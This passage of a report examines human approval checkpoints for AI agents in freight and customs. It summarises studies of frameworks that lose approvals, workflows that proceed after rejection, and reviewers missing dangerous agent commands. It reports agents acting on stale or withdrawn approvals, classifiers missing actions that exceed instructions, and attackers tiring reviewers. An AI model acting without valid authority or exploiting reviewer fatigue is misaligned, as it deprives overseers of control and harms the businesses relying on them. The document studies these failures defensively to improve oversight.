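There is little evidence so far that any of these measures shortens investigations or reduces errors. Kainan and Hershman describe the parts of their system but report no results from using it, and Fatouros and colleagues offer a plan for testing theirs. In the Singapore Consensus, a report on AI safety research, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) include auditability, traceable identity and validated deployment among ten principles for managing agents, but they acknowledge that the evidence is much more mature for some principles than for others.

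A customs broker could run its own test of whether detailed logs and version records help investigators find the causes of errors. It could take 20 past errors with known causes and ask investigators who hadn't worked on them to find each cause. The investigators would get the full log and version record for a randomly chosen half of the errors, and only the filed entry and the emails for the rest. The broker could then compare how long each investigation took and how often the investigators found the right cause. With only 20 errors, the test would detect only a large difference, but a small one might not justify the cost of a more detailed log than the law requires.

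## Approve and reject buttons: a test of whether agents obey them

A log can show that a manager rejected a booking at 10:44 even though the truck is already on its way to the warehouse. The reject button and the booking system are separate software, so something has to connect them. *Auditable Authorization for LLM Agents* (Deng, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested this connection at three points: the language model that acts on the decision, the framework that pauses and restarts the agent, and the workflow that leads from the decision to the action.

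### Two obligations

The researchers judge a checkpoint by two standards. Refusal safety requires that the agent never take a rejected action, even one it later reverses. Authorization completeness requires that the agent take an approved action within a set number of steps, as long as the action is still possible and any conditions on the approval still hold. If a manager approves one load and rejects another, the agent must book the first and not the second.

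Either standard is easy to meet by itself. On the 100 main test cases, a program that did nothing prevented all the rejected actions but completed no approved ones, while one that did everything carried out all the actions, both approved and rejected. The researchers therefore ran each case twice from the same starting data, once with "Approve" and once with "Reject". They then checked the resulting records, because an agent may write that it has canceled an order when it hasn't.

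### Models: seven unfinished approvals in 300

The model tests used τ-bench, a public set of simulated customer-service tasks such as canceling orders and changing addresses. GPT-6.1-Sol completed 96 of its 100 approved cases, Claude Haiku 5.5 completed 97, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash completed all 100. No model carried out a rejected action in any of the 300 cases.

Most of the seven failures came from agents asking too often. In one case, GPT-6.1-Sol canceled an order and then asked again about a second cancellation that the customer had already approved. In another, it stopped to disclose a price difference, which may have been correct. It also confused the address on a customer's profile with the address on an order. Claude Haiku 5.5 lost track of an approved exchange it was supposed to make later in the conversation.

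In 3,300 more runs, all with approvals, the models left 68 unfinished, or about 2%. The researchers chose cases likely to cause trouble and ran the same ones repeatedly, so this is not an estimate of how often approvals fail in ordinary use. Restating exactly which actions the approval covered raised GPT-6.1-Sol's completions from 142 to 150 out of 150 on a shared set of 30 tasks. Claude Haiku 5.5 did no better with the restatement, so a freight company could try it but shouldn't rely on it.

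A checkpoint could lose its benefit if the agent fails to act on even 2% of approvals. In the earlier project-cargo example, reviewing a quote gained the broker $157 on average after staff time and wrongly rejected quotes. If the agent also failed to send 2% of the approved quotes, each worth $12,000 in profit, and nobody noticed, the gain would become a loss of more than $60 per quote. A model that asks again only causes a delay, because the manager sees the question.

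### Frameworks: approvals that disappear after a pause

An agent framework passes a model's requests to its tools. It also saves the agent's work while a person decides whether to approve an action, then resumes the work afterward. To separate the framework's mistakes from the model's, the researchers kept the proposed actions and the decisions the same and varied how the approvals reached the agent.

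Google's Agent Development Kit (ADK) lost one of two approvals when both arrived in the same message. In three tasks, an agent proposed canceling two orders. Both cancellations went through when the approvals came one after the other or in separate messages. When one message contained both approvals, only one cancellation went through, in all three tasks and with all three models. A freight manager who selects two bookings and clicks "approve all" could therefore get only one of them.

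The same study found no such loss in OpenAI's framework or in another called LangGraph. OpenAI's *Human in the loop* describes a design that returns every pending approval as a separate item to approve or reject. This probably helps, because the software never has to work out which action a general "yes" refers to.

CrewAI, another framework, failed to carry out 336 of 672 approved actions. The failures happened when a later step had to combine parallel branches of the agent's work, or when a step chose which branch to run next. CrewAI saved the approval but no longer had the approved work on its list of pending tasks. In customs, for example, one branch might finish valuing the goods while another waits for a broker to approve the tariff code. After this failure, the log would show the broker's approval, but the agent would never file the entry.

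Losing exactly half of the approved actions suggests a fixed fault rather than random errors. The 672 approvals came from running 42 proposed actions 16 times each, so the result would fit eight set-ups that always failed and eight that always worked. A company could therefore lose anywhere from none to all of its approved actions, depending on how often it uses the faulty pattern. CrewAI also prevented all 672 rejected actions, but this is weaker evidence that it obeys rejections, because a branch that never restarts can't carry out a rejected action either.

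The researchers made an unofficial repair to a copy of CrewAI 1.15.37 so that it kept track of unfinished branches, and all 672 approvals then went through. According to its changelog, CrewAI had already fixed "multiple bugs" in its human-approval system in an earlier release. Google (2026) lists three ADK releases since 2.14.0, the version tested, with the latest dated November 25. Neither company appears to have replied publicly to the findings. A logistics company should therefore test the version it runs and repeat the test after every update.

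### Workflows: four that went ahead after "Reject"

n8n is a tool for building automations by connecting steps in a diagram. Deng and colleagues started with 5,606 public n8n workflows, selected 100 with approval steps they could interpret, and were able to compare both decisions in 59. They ran the original steps but intercepted the outgoing requests, so no real customer received a message. After "Reject", 55 workflows stopped the protected action and four carried it out.

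Three of the four workflows waited for a person to respond but never checked which button the person had pressed. They sent a customer reply, queued a video or published a social media post even after "Reject". The fourth took the correct branch after "Reject", but that branch wrote "Approved" in the status field. Changing the word to "Pending" fixed it. With the same error in freight, a program that books every load marked "Approved" would hire a truck for a rejected load, and the record would show that a person had approved it.

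This mistake is easy to make on other platforms too. Elastic's *waitForApproval* describes a similar approval step, which counts as successfully completed even when the reviewer declines the request. The workflow then continues unless its designer has added a condition that checks the answer. n8n's *Human-in-the-loop for tools* describes a safer design that attaches the approval to the tool, so "Deny" cancels the action.

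Four failures in 59 is about 7%, but some public workflows may be examples that nobody uses for real work, so the rate in real use may differ. The result is more useful as a warning about audits, because all four workflows contained an approval step and would have passed an audit that only checked for one. A company that plants errors to measure how many its reviewers catch also needs to check whether each rejected error still reaches the booking system, since a workflow like these could let every error through even if the reviewer caught them all.

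### When an approval goes stale

The researchers also tested what happens when the facts change after an approval, using simulated bank accounts and a framework called Agno. A customer approved a transfer on the condition that a set reserve stayed in the account. Before the agent resumed, another authorized payment went through, so the transfer would now break the condition. With each of the three models, the agent made the transfer anyway in all four of these runs.

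In a related test, the customer withdrew approval for one transfer and approved a different one. The agent carried out the old transfer before it processed the new message. The framework had stored the first approval as permission to run a specific action, and a later message didn't cancel it. The same fault occurred in all four banking cases, though four are too few to give a failure rate, and the researchers had to adapt the set-up for two of the models.

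Suppose that at 9 a.m. a freight manager approves an offer to carry 20 loads at $1,000 each, on the condition that a truck costs no more than $910. A truck costs $830 then, so the broker expects to earn $3,400. By 3 p.m. a truck costs $1,030. If the agent now confirms the booking at the approved rate, the broker will lose $600.

The condition can get lost even earlier. CrewAI's documentation describes an option in which a language model sorts a person's written feedback into one of several preset outcomes. If the only outcomes are "approved" and "rejected", the answer "yes, if trucks stay under $910" will probably become "approved". The approval form therefore needs a separate field for the maximum price.

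*Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) found the same weakness in other software. LangChain's approval feature and the OpenHands coding framework both run an approved action without rechecking whether the approval or the outside facts have changed. The paper also examines 17 security flaws that the makers of three agent products had fixed. In five, an approval remained in force after something relevant had changed, such as the contents of an approved script. In the other 12, the software did something the approval did not cover, sometimes because the screen had left out part of the command.

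Telling an agent to respect changed approvals isn't enough. Santos-Grueiro told five models to make a change only while its approval and conditions still held, then altered one of these during the task. When the models weren't notified, GPT-5.6 Sol completed 25 of 36 tasks without valid authority, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 completed 30. When they were notified, GPT-5.6 Sol completed one such task and Claude Sonnet 5.5 completed none. Giving the models a tool to check for changes worked for GPT-5.6 Sol, which used it in 34 of 36 tasks. Claude Sonnet 5.5 used it in only 12 and still completed 22 tasks without authority.

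A notice is also useless if the framework runs the approved action before the model has another turn. The final check therefore belongs in the separate program that holds the booking system's login. Bindschaedler, Kossmann and colleagues (2026) explain in *Guarded Commits* that this program shouldn't rely on a log entry such as "Alice approved", because it doesn't identify what she approved or under which rules. Their design compares the pending action with the exact version the person saw. They have tested it only on records of past work, including code reviews and translations, so its effect in live use is unknown.

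### How long an approval should last

An expiry time limits how much the facts can change, but it can't replace a fresh check. Suppose the truck price in the example changes each hour by an independent random amount with a standard deviation of $40. After *t* hours the standard deviation is $40 × √*t*. The condition fails if the price has risen by more than $80. The probability of this is about 2% after one hour, 16% after four and 21% after six. With a one-hour expiry, a booking made just before the deadline would still have about a 2% chance of breaking the condition. If the program looks up the price immediately before booking, it can catch these cases too.

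Expiry is most useful when an approval depends on facts that software can't look up. A manager may approve an expensive truck because the customer said on the phone that a factory was about to run out of parts. If the factory then finds some, no database will show it. An approval like this could expire after an hour and require the manager to confirm it. Elastic's 24-hour default limits how long the workflow waits for an answer, not how long the answer remains valid.

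The program must also decide which changes matter. Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026), in *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, point out that checking for any change to a record will flag harmless updates. If a trucking company corrects its phone number, the booking can go ahead, but if its insurance lapses, a person has to review the booking again. For a truck booking, the program could check the price, the pickup time, the insurance, the safety status and the customer's remaining credit. A short list like this spares reviewers needless requests, but it won't catch a change that its author forgot to include.

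These checks have to apply to the same approval. Suppose a manager approves a truck at $830, approves it again when the price rises to $900, and then withdraws the second approval. If a program checks separately whether any approval is still active and whether any approval matches the current price, the first approval passes one check and the second passes the other, so the program books the truck at $900 without permission. Each approval should therefore have its own price, conditions and expiry time, and the program should be able to use it only once.

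### Tests a logistics company can run

The company can run paired tests on a copy of its booking or filing system. It restores the same data before each run, changes only the decision, and then checks whether the booking was made. UiPath's *Add human approval to a workflow* tells users to test both branches, with simulated decisions if necessary. Checking only which branch ran would have missed the n8n workflow that took the "Reject" path but wrote "Approved".

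| Situation | Decision | Correct result |
|---|---|---|
| One proposed booking | Approve in one run, reject in the other | One booking, then none |
| Two bookings answered in one message | Approve both, then approve only one | Two bookings, then only the approved one |
| One branch finishes while another waits | Approve after a restart | One booking |
| Truck price passes the limit during the pause | Approve before the price rises | No booking, and a new request |
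| Manager switches to another trucking company | Withdraw the first approval, approve the second | A booking with the second company only |
| Nobody answers | None | No booking, and an alert |

The number of runs needed depends on the kind of fault. A missing check in a workflow fails every time, so one pair of runs for each path will usually find it. Ruling out a model that drops 2% of approved actions takes about 150 clean runs, spread over different kinds of shipments, by the 3/*n* rule for samples without errors.

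Tests can't cover every situation, so the company still needs the nightly comparison of its log with the live system. It should check for both approved actions that never happened and actions missing from the log.

| Log | Booking system | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Approved | No booking | Check that the approval is still valid, then book or ask again |
| Rejected | Booking exists | Cancel at once and suspend that workflow |
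| No decision recorded | Booking exists | Find out whether a person had to approve it and how the agent got around the check |
| Approved at $830 | Booked at $900 | Treat as unapproved until a manager has seen the new price |

A nightly check may be enough for customs entries, but it is too slow for a truck due at a warehouse in two hours. Each approval should therefore have a deadline for the resulting booking, such as ten minutes, and the software should alert a person if the booking hasn't been made by then.

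The program shouldn't automatically repeat a booking that seems to be missing. The trucking company may have accepted it just before the connection failed, in which case a second request would hire a second truck. Bindschaedler and colleagues suggest attaching a code derived from the approval to every attempt, so the receiving system can detect a repeat. This works only if the trucking company's software supports such codes. If it doesn't, an employee should call the company before trying again.

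## Human reviewers of coding agents: how many errors they catch

No logistics company appears to have published what share of its AI agents' errors human reviewers catch. The best figures come from software development. Coding agents write programs and run commands on a developer's computer, and many ask permission first. A developer may answer dozens or hundreds of these requests a day, and the software can record every answer. Many projects also publish their code reviews, so researchers can follow the same reviewer for months.

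### A dangerous command among routine ones

In August 2026, Anthropic replaced permission requests in its coding agent, Claude Code, with a classifier by default on most subscription plans. The classifier is a model that reads a proposed action and allows or blocks it. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) presents Anthropic's evidence for the change. Anthropic sells Claude Code, so it had a commercial interest in the results.

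Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in a test environment, not on their own projects. They knew someone was evaluating them, but not which behavior mattered. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did no harm because only the text had changed.

The testers rejected 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. The classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reports how often the two disagreed, and subtraction gives the remaining cells in the table.

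| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Testers caught six of the 116 commands that the classifier missed, about 5%, compared with 15% of those it blocked. Adding a tester to the classifier would have raised the share caught from 89.0% to 89.6%. A freight broker that relies on staff to catch what its automatic flags miss would probably have a similar problem, because an error that software fails to flag often looks normal to a person too.

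The testers had little reason to protect code that wasn't theirs, so developers working on their own projects might do better. But the testers knew they were being evaluated, and the commands were clearly dangerous, which may have helped them catch more. Anthropic also doesn't report how many safe commands the testers or the classifier blocked in this study. This is a bigger gap in the evidence, because a classifier that blocked every command would have scored 100%.

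Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an earlier engineering page, partly fills that gap. The classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real actions from employees' sessions and missed 17% of 52 real actions that went beyond an agent's instructions. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly classed it as something the user had agreed to. Anthropic advises people to keep reviewing high-stakes changes themselves, and repeats this in the August announcement.

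The company's comparison of real sessions is weaker evidence than its experiment, because users chose between manual approval and the classifier and may have used manual approval for riskier jobs. Among sessions that the company's safety system had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a severe harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with the classifier.

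Users approve 97% of individual permission requests in Claude Code but reject 39% of the plans it proposes. Most commands are safe, so the 97% doesn't prove that users are careless. The 39% doesn't measure how many errors they catch, since they may reject a sound plan to ask for something else. The gap suggests that people engage more with a plan for a whole task than with each command. A freight manager could approve the port, the trucking company and a maximum price together, and software could then enforce those choices.

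### How much of the problem is fatigue

Approval fatigue is the fall in a reviewer's attention as requests accumulate. Anthropic found that testers caught about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two rates come from different people. Testers who reached 50 requests may have clicked faster from the start, and Anthropic doesn't say how many testers were in each group.

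Even if fatigue caused the whole drop, it would explain only a small part of the failure. If every tester had done as well as those at the start of a session, they would still have approved 83% of the dangerous commands.

Researchers studied these problems long before language models existed. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge observed that automating routine work leaves people to supervise it while depriving them of the practice they need to step in. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) summarizes later research, which found that people monitor reliable automation less closely and tend to defer to a system's recommendation instead of looking for independent evidence, a tendency called automation bias. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) applies this work to agents and argues that long use of AI also weakens the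 skills that reviewers need.

How often errors occur may matter as much as session length. *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* (Wauters, 2026) describes a browser game in which players approved or denied a coding agent's commands against the clock. The average player caught about two-thirds of the threats, far more than Anthropic's testers did. But about 34% of the commands were threats, and players knew to look for them. The two tests also used different people and commands, so error frequency may explain only part of the difference.

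A freight broker that plants errors to measure its reviewers' detection rate should therefore keep them rare. If 50 of the 150 quotes in a queue are wrong, reviewers will soon notice and start checking everything. Mixing the same 50 errors into 5,000 quotes would give a more realistic figure.

Reducing the number of requests didn't help in an experiment reported in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026). The 113 participants, none of whom worked in the software industry, supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions, such as reading bank transactions or buying a $25 airport lounge pass, went beyond what the user had asked for.

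| How the assistant got permission | Average number of requests | Unauthorized actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Person approved every action | 18.0 | 60% |
| Model approved some actions and sent the rest to a person | 10.0 | 54% |
| Person wrote rules in advance: allow, ask or never | 10.9 | 40% |

People in the second group spent about 12 seconds on each request, compared with 8 in the first, but didn't block any more of the unauthorized actions. Those who wrote rules mostly chose "ask". When the assistant then asked, they approved 67% of the unauthorized actions, compared with 40% in the first group. Perhaps writing the rules had already made them feel protected.

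Some of these approvals may not have been mistakes. In the first group, 88% of people let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, although nobody had asked it to. Many of them probably thought the call was a good idea. A freight reviewer has a similar choice when an agent adds cargo insurance that the customer didn't request. The company needs to decide in advance whether that counts as an error.

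Attackers may also try to tire reviewers, according to work by Google DeepMind described in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*. A cargo thief could send a broker dozens of requests for harmless changes to a pickup before requesting a change of driver. Grouping requests by shipment, with the change of driver at the top, would make this trick harder.

### Whether reviewers become less careful over months

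*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) covers public reviews of pull requests, which are proposed code changes awaiting approval. The data include 11,429 reviews over about seven months in 2025 by 400 people, each of whom had reviewed at least ten pull requests from coding agents. The approval rate rose from 30.1% in the earlier half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the later half. The change was larger between the first and last tenths.

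| | First tenth of each person's reviews | Last tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Approved | 27.9% | 42.4% |
| Changes requested | 11.2% | 5.6% |
| Comments on specific lines, per review | 1.01 | 0.79 |

The remaining reviews made comments without approving the code or requesting changes.

Approval rates rose only for agents' code. In January 2025, reviewers' approval rate was 30.7% for agents' code and 37.8% for people's code in the same projects. By July, the rate for agents had risen to 41.7%. The rate for people fell to 29.1% in June and was lower still in July, when there were few reviews.

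The agents may simply have improved. Their makers updated them during 2025, and the researchers had no direct measure of code quality. The comparison with human code can't rule this out, because better agents would also get more approvals while the approval rate for human code stayed flat or fell.

Yu and colleagues lean toward habituation, meaning that reviewers checked less carefully after many good experiences. The people whose approvals rose most also tended to cut their comments most, but better code would also give reviewers less to comment on. Their stronger argument is that approvals rose with each person's experience more than with the calendar date. This makes software updates a less likely explanation, since an update reaches everyone at about the same time. However, reviewers may also have learned which tasks to give an agent and how to describe them.

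The median wait between submission and review rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, but this includes time in the queue, so it doesn't show whether reviewers spent longer examining each pull request.

The study is good evidence that reviewers changed their behavior, but it doesn't show that they missed more errors. A customs firm whose brokers approve more of an agent's codes each month could test whether they are missing more errors by planting equally difficult ones in January and June. Meanwhile, the firm could rotate reviewers and have a second person check long runs of approvals, as the researchers advise.

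The firm's software also shouldn't treat a long run of approvals as standing permission. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 for *Let the Agent Do It?*. They warn that repeated approval may reflect fatigue instead of a stable preference. If a manager approves the same trucking company 20 times in a busy week, adding it to the approved list should remain a separate decision.

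### Errors that survive a longer look

People who have several minutes to examine finished work catch more errors, but still miss many. Dissanayake and colleagues asked 36 Python programmers to each complete six tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, failed an automatic check in two, and in the other two passed the check but broke a requirement, which the researchers call a silent defect. The instructions warned participants that the checks covered only basic functions.

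The programmers readily noticed the failed checks but fixed only 28 of the 71 silent defects (39%). In 34 of the 43 cases where a defect remained, they rated their confidence in the code at 4 or 5 out of 5. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they didn't. Some of the extra time probably went into the repair, so the difference doesn't prove that slower review finds more errors.

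A customs reviewer who deals well with empty fields may likewise give a manager false confidence about shirts filed under the wrong fiber.

Feedback may help reviewers catch more errors. After three tasks, the researchers showed participants their results, and the share of silent defects they fixed rose from 28% to 51%. Every participant received feedback, so practice could explain some of the gain. Participants also seemed more alert after a visible failure, but only briefly. They fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a failed check, and one of 11 when a correct task came in between. The samples are small, but these results support telling freight reviewers regularly which planted errors they missed, instead of relying on one training session.

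### A clearer display made people more confident

Another way to help reviewers is to improve what they see. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) tested this in three studies of 12 people each, all employees of a large technology company. Their agent, Magentic-UI, browses the web and shows the user a record of its steps with screenshots.

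In the first study, participants ran several tasks at once. One was to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts were wrong. In six attempts, the agent couldn't find the child's ticket price and estimated it, and only three people noticed. A freight agent that estimates a missing terminal fee could cause the same kind of error.

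The second study compared three summaries of the agent's work. People recognized 39% of the wrong answers as wrong when shown a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a written summary linked to evidence, and 65% with a list of requirements and assumptions. The tasks differed between the displays, so the ranking is uncertain. People who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process looked reasonable, which is a good reason to show freight reviewers more than a list of steps.

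For the third study, the researchers combined the list with the full record and linked each item to its evidence. Participants judged four answers with the old display and four with the new one. Half of the answers were wrong.

| | Old display | New display |
|---|---|---|
| All answers judged correctly | 35 of 48 | 37 of 48 |
| Wrong answers caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Correct answers rejected | 2 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
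| Average time when catching an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The counts are calculated from the accuracy and confidence figures that Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues published. Reviewers caught no more errors with the new display, and their small gain in accuracy came entirely from fewer false rejections. With only 12 participants, even the gain in speed could be due to chance.

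The rise in misplaced confidence may have come from an avoidable flaw in the new display, which put a green check mark beside each requirement that the agent's record listed as complete, even if the record was wrong. A freight screen could repeat this mistake by showing "Port confirmed" just because the agent wrote that it had checked the port. It would be safer to show the customer's own words beside the port the agent chose, and to use check marks only for facts that separate software has verified.

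### Requests that don't describe the effect

Some approval requests don't contain enough information for anyone to judge them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 290 public reports of coding agents damaging or exposing files, or of flaws that could let them do so. Problems with user review contributed to 105 of the reports. In 80 of these, the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31, the approval request was uninformative. A few involved both.

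The requests showed the command but not what it would do to the user's files. A request to run a script called setup.py looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever code the script contains. People are more likely to report dramatic failures, so these counts don't show how common uninformative requests are in ordinary use.

The request "Assign load 48213 to carrier 7719" has the same weakness in freight. A useful request would state that the broker is about to pay $1,240 to a trucking company it has never used, and will owe a fee if it cancels after 3 p.m.

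Zhong and colleagues built a file system that holds an agent's changes until the user has seen their actual effects and accepted them. It also lets the agent inspect and undo its own changes. Agents corrected the damage in eight of 11 tasks with hidden side effects, and the user could still reject the changes in the other three. The same approach would work for a draft customs entry, but an email to a trucking company takes effect when it arrives, so the reviewer has to see its likely effect before the agent sends it.

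### The measured rates in the decision rule

The measured detection rates can be used for *d* in the earlier rule that review is worthwhile when *p* × *L* × *d* exceeds its cost. The table applies them to the $180,000 project-cargo quote, which has a 3% chance of a $30,000 error. The last column shows the smallest expected loss, *p* × *L*, that justifies an $8 review.

| Reviewers | Detection rate | Benefit of reviewing the $180,000 quote | Expected loss that justifies an $8 review |
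|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's testers, after 50 requests | 5% | $45 | $160 |
| Anthropic's testers, overall | 13.6% | $122 | $59 |
| Programmers facing silent defects | 39% | $351 | $21 |
| People checking a web agent's answers | 54% | $486 | $15 |
| People approving every action in Yan's simulation | 60% | $540 | $13 |

The earlier $900 truckload had an expected loss of $9, so an $8 review would not be worthwhile at any of these groups' catch rates. A $150 review of the project cargo would lose money at the testers' overall rate and gain about $200 at the programmers' rate. The 60% catch rate used in the earlier freight examples is at the top of this range. At 13.6%, checking a new product's tariff code before a year of monthly shipments would save $163 instead of the $720 saved at 60%, only $13 more than the specialist's $150 fee.

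False rejections can make review cost more than it saves. With the old display, people rejected two of 24 correct answers, or about 8%. If reviewers rejected correct project-cargo quotes at that rate and each rejection lost $12,000 of profit, false rejections would cost about $970 per quote, more than a perfect reviewer could save. Two rejections are too few to give a reliable rate, but a display that prevents false rejections could be worth buying even if it doesn't help reviewers catch more errors.

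The rule also treats *d* as fixed, although it may fall as the queue grows. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that sending more actions to a tiring reviewer can therefore make an agent less safe. Suppose an agent takes 500 actions a day, of which 10 are wrong, and the reviewer catches 17% of errors in the first 50 actions and 5% after that. If the errors are evenly spread, reviewing everything catches an average of 0.62 errors a day. If the reviewer instead checks only 40 flagged actions that contain six of the errors, the average rises to 1.02, about 60% more.

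That result depends on how well the flag picks out errors. If the flag selected 40 actions at random, they would contain less than one error on average, and the reviewer would catch about 0.14 errors. The company would then do better to review every action, if it could.

For small loads, a second automated check may be worth more than a human reviewer. Suppose the check costs two cents per quote and wrongly blocks 0.4% of correct quotes, the rate Anthropic measured for its classifier. With $100 of profit at stake on the $900 load, false alarms add 39 cents per quote, so the check is worth its cost if it catches as few as 5% of errors. Anthropic's 89% figure doesn't apply here, because recognizing a dangerous command is different from noticing that a customer wanted a refrigerated truck.

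Anthropic's classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations, which might lead it to a bad decision. The broker could use a similar checker, which would extract the booking details from the customer's email and compare them with the agent's proposed booking. If the checker and the agent use the same model, they may misread the email in the same way, so the broker should test the checker on errors the agent has made.

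### What may be different in logistics

Licensed specialists might catch more than these reviewers did. Dissanayake and colleagues found self-rated beginners fixed 17% of silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. The study included only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, but the pattern suggests knowing the subject helps. Experience with AI agents made no clear difference. A customs firm choosing reviewers should therefore value knowledge of the tariff over experience with AI agents.

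Expertise and high stakes don't guarantee attention, though. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of an agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, about the same as the 67% among other developers. For six of the seven types of action, developers of safety-critical systems reported more approvals without close review than others did. These results are self-reported, and developers who use agents more may have more chances to be careless. In logistics, a customs broker who examines every tariff code may still approve a change to the importer's address without checking it closely.

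Freight companies can also give reviewers fewer, larger decisions. A specialist who sees ten project-cargo quotes a day won't reach 50 requests. Fewer requests alone may not be enough, because Anthropic's testers missed most dangerous commands even early in a session, and Yan's participants did no better with fewer requests. Neither experiment involved anything like a $30,000 loss, so the effect of larger decisions remains untested. Some logistics work, such as clearing thousands of low-value parcels a day, is closer to coding than to project cargo.

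The third difference is that a freight reviewer can often compare an agent's answer with an invoice, a specification sheet or a contract. Wu and colleagues found that developers who inspected the exact changes to a program were less likely to approve four types of sensitive action without close review. This may only mean that careful people both inspect changes and review sensitive actions closely. In the display study, participants had the evidence on screen and a browser to check it, yet missed nearly half of the wrong answers. They often verified the easy parts, such as the arithmetic, and overlooked an error elsewhere. A customs broker could confirm that the invoice total is right and miss an error in the shirt's fiber content.

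Coding studies have partly tested whether expertise, fewer requests and visible evidence help reviewers catch errors, but nobody appears to have tested this with logistics staff who review an AI agent. Field studies of warehouses and stock ordering have examined whether staff improve on older software's decisions by overriding them.

A customs firm could test whether brokers catch more errors when they read the documents and choose a code before seeing the agent's. It would plant wrong codes among real draft entries and randomly divide the entries into two groups, with brokers seeing the agent's code from the start in only one of them. Telling a 40% detection rate from a 60% one would take about 100 planted errors in each group. At one planted error per 50 entries, the test would need 10,000 entries in total, which is less than a day's exceptions at UPS but months of work for a small broker.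 The firm would also need to remove every planted error before filing.

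## Human overrides in warehouses, stock ordering and forecasting

A reviewer who edits an agent's proposal can make it worse. Researchers have studied this problem for about two decades in retail and supply chains, where staff have long been free to change, or override, what their software recommends. Unlike a freight agent, that software never had to interpret a customer's email, and most of it is older than ChatGPT. The profit figures from these studies are therefore a poor guide to the value of overriding an agent. The findings on when people improve a recommendation apply better to agents, because they depend mostly on what the person knows.

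### Two trials with opposite results

*Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs* (Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele, 2025) reports the best recent trial, which was run at a US car parts chain. Merchants, the employees who manage what the stores stock, could change the software's sales forecast for some products but not others before it went into the stock algorithm. Letting them make changes raised profit by 4.92% on average. The deadline for submissions was December 2022, according to the journal's *Introduction to the Special Issue on the Human-Algorithm Connection*, so the trial probably took place before language models reached most offices.

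An earlier study by two of the same researchers, Kesavan and Kushwaha's *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants’ Discretionary Power to Override* (2020), found the reverse. Software at a car-parts retailer picked products to remove from particular stores, and merchants could keep them there. For each of about 4,400 products, the retailer followed the software in a random 15% of the stores and the merchants in the rest. Overall, the merchants' overrides cut profit by 5.77%. They raised profit on products with growing sales but lowered it on mature and declining ones.

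The results may differ because merchants in the later trial corrected an input and the algorithm still calculated the stock, whereas in the earlier trial they replaced the algorithm's decision. The earlier trial also covered only products the software had marked for removal, which merchants may have been reluctant to give up, so the two results don't prove that correcting inputs is better. Correcting inputs is still a sensible design for freight. If the agent chose the wrong port, a reviewer would correct the port and let the pricing engine run again instead of typing in a new price.

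The trials had similar results for new products. In the later one, merchants' changes cut the forecasts' mean squared error by 61% for growing products but barely affected it for established ones, according to Kesavan and colleagues' web appendix. When a part is new, software has little sales history to learn from, and a merchant may have heard from the supplier how many cars will need it. In the metals pricing trial, people also did better than the models on unusual orders.

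Nearly all of the gain came from the fifth of products with the highest gross margins. Changes to some low-margin products reduced profit. If merchants had changed forecasts for only the top 30% of products, the total gain would have been about 7% larger, though that cutoff is easy to pick in hindsight. Merchants seem to have overridden forecasts out of habit rather than concentrating on the products where they helped. Among established products, they changed the forecast for 82% of the high-margin ones and 79% of the low-margin ones, but profit rose on the high-margin products and showed no clear change on the low-margin ones.

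### Large cuts, small increases

Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues collected more than 60,000 forecasts from four companies for the classic study of overrides in supply chains, *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments* (2009). Their working paper, *Producing more efficient demand forecasts* (2006), describes a retailer and three manufacturers, which made pharmaceuticals, food and household products. The data run from 2003 to 2005. Simple statistical software produced a forecast for each product, and planners then met colleagues from sales, marketing and production to agree a final figure. The manufacturers changed between 61% and 92% of their forecasts, and the retailer changed about a tenth.

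In three of the four companies, the changes improved accuracy on average. Larger changes tended to help more, while smaller ones often made forecasts less accurate. Planners were much better at lowering forecasts than at raising them. The table uses the working paper's figures, which may differ slightly from the published ones. "Smaller" and "larger" mean below and above the median change.

| Change to the forecast | Smaller changes in the right direction | Larger changes in the right direction | Average error before the change | Average error after |
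|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturers, increase | 55% | 74% | 29.1% | 39.6% |
| Manufacturers, cut | 63% | 79% | 46.9% | 26.6% |
| Retailer, increase | 36% | 61% | 32.1% | 64.9% |
| Retailer, cut | 77% | 82% | 40.9% | 28.5% |

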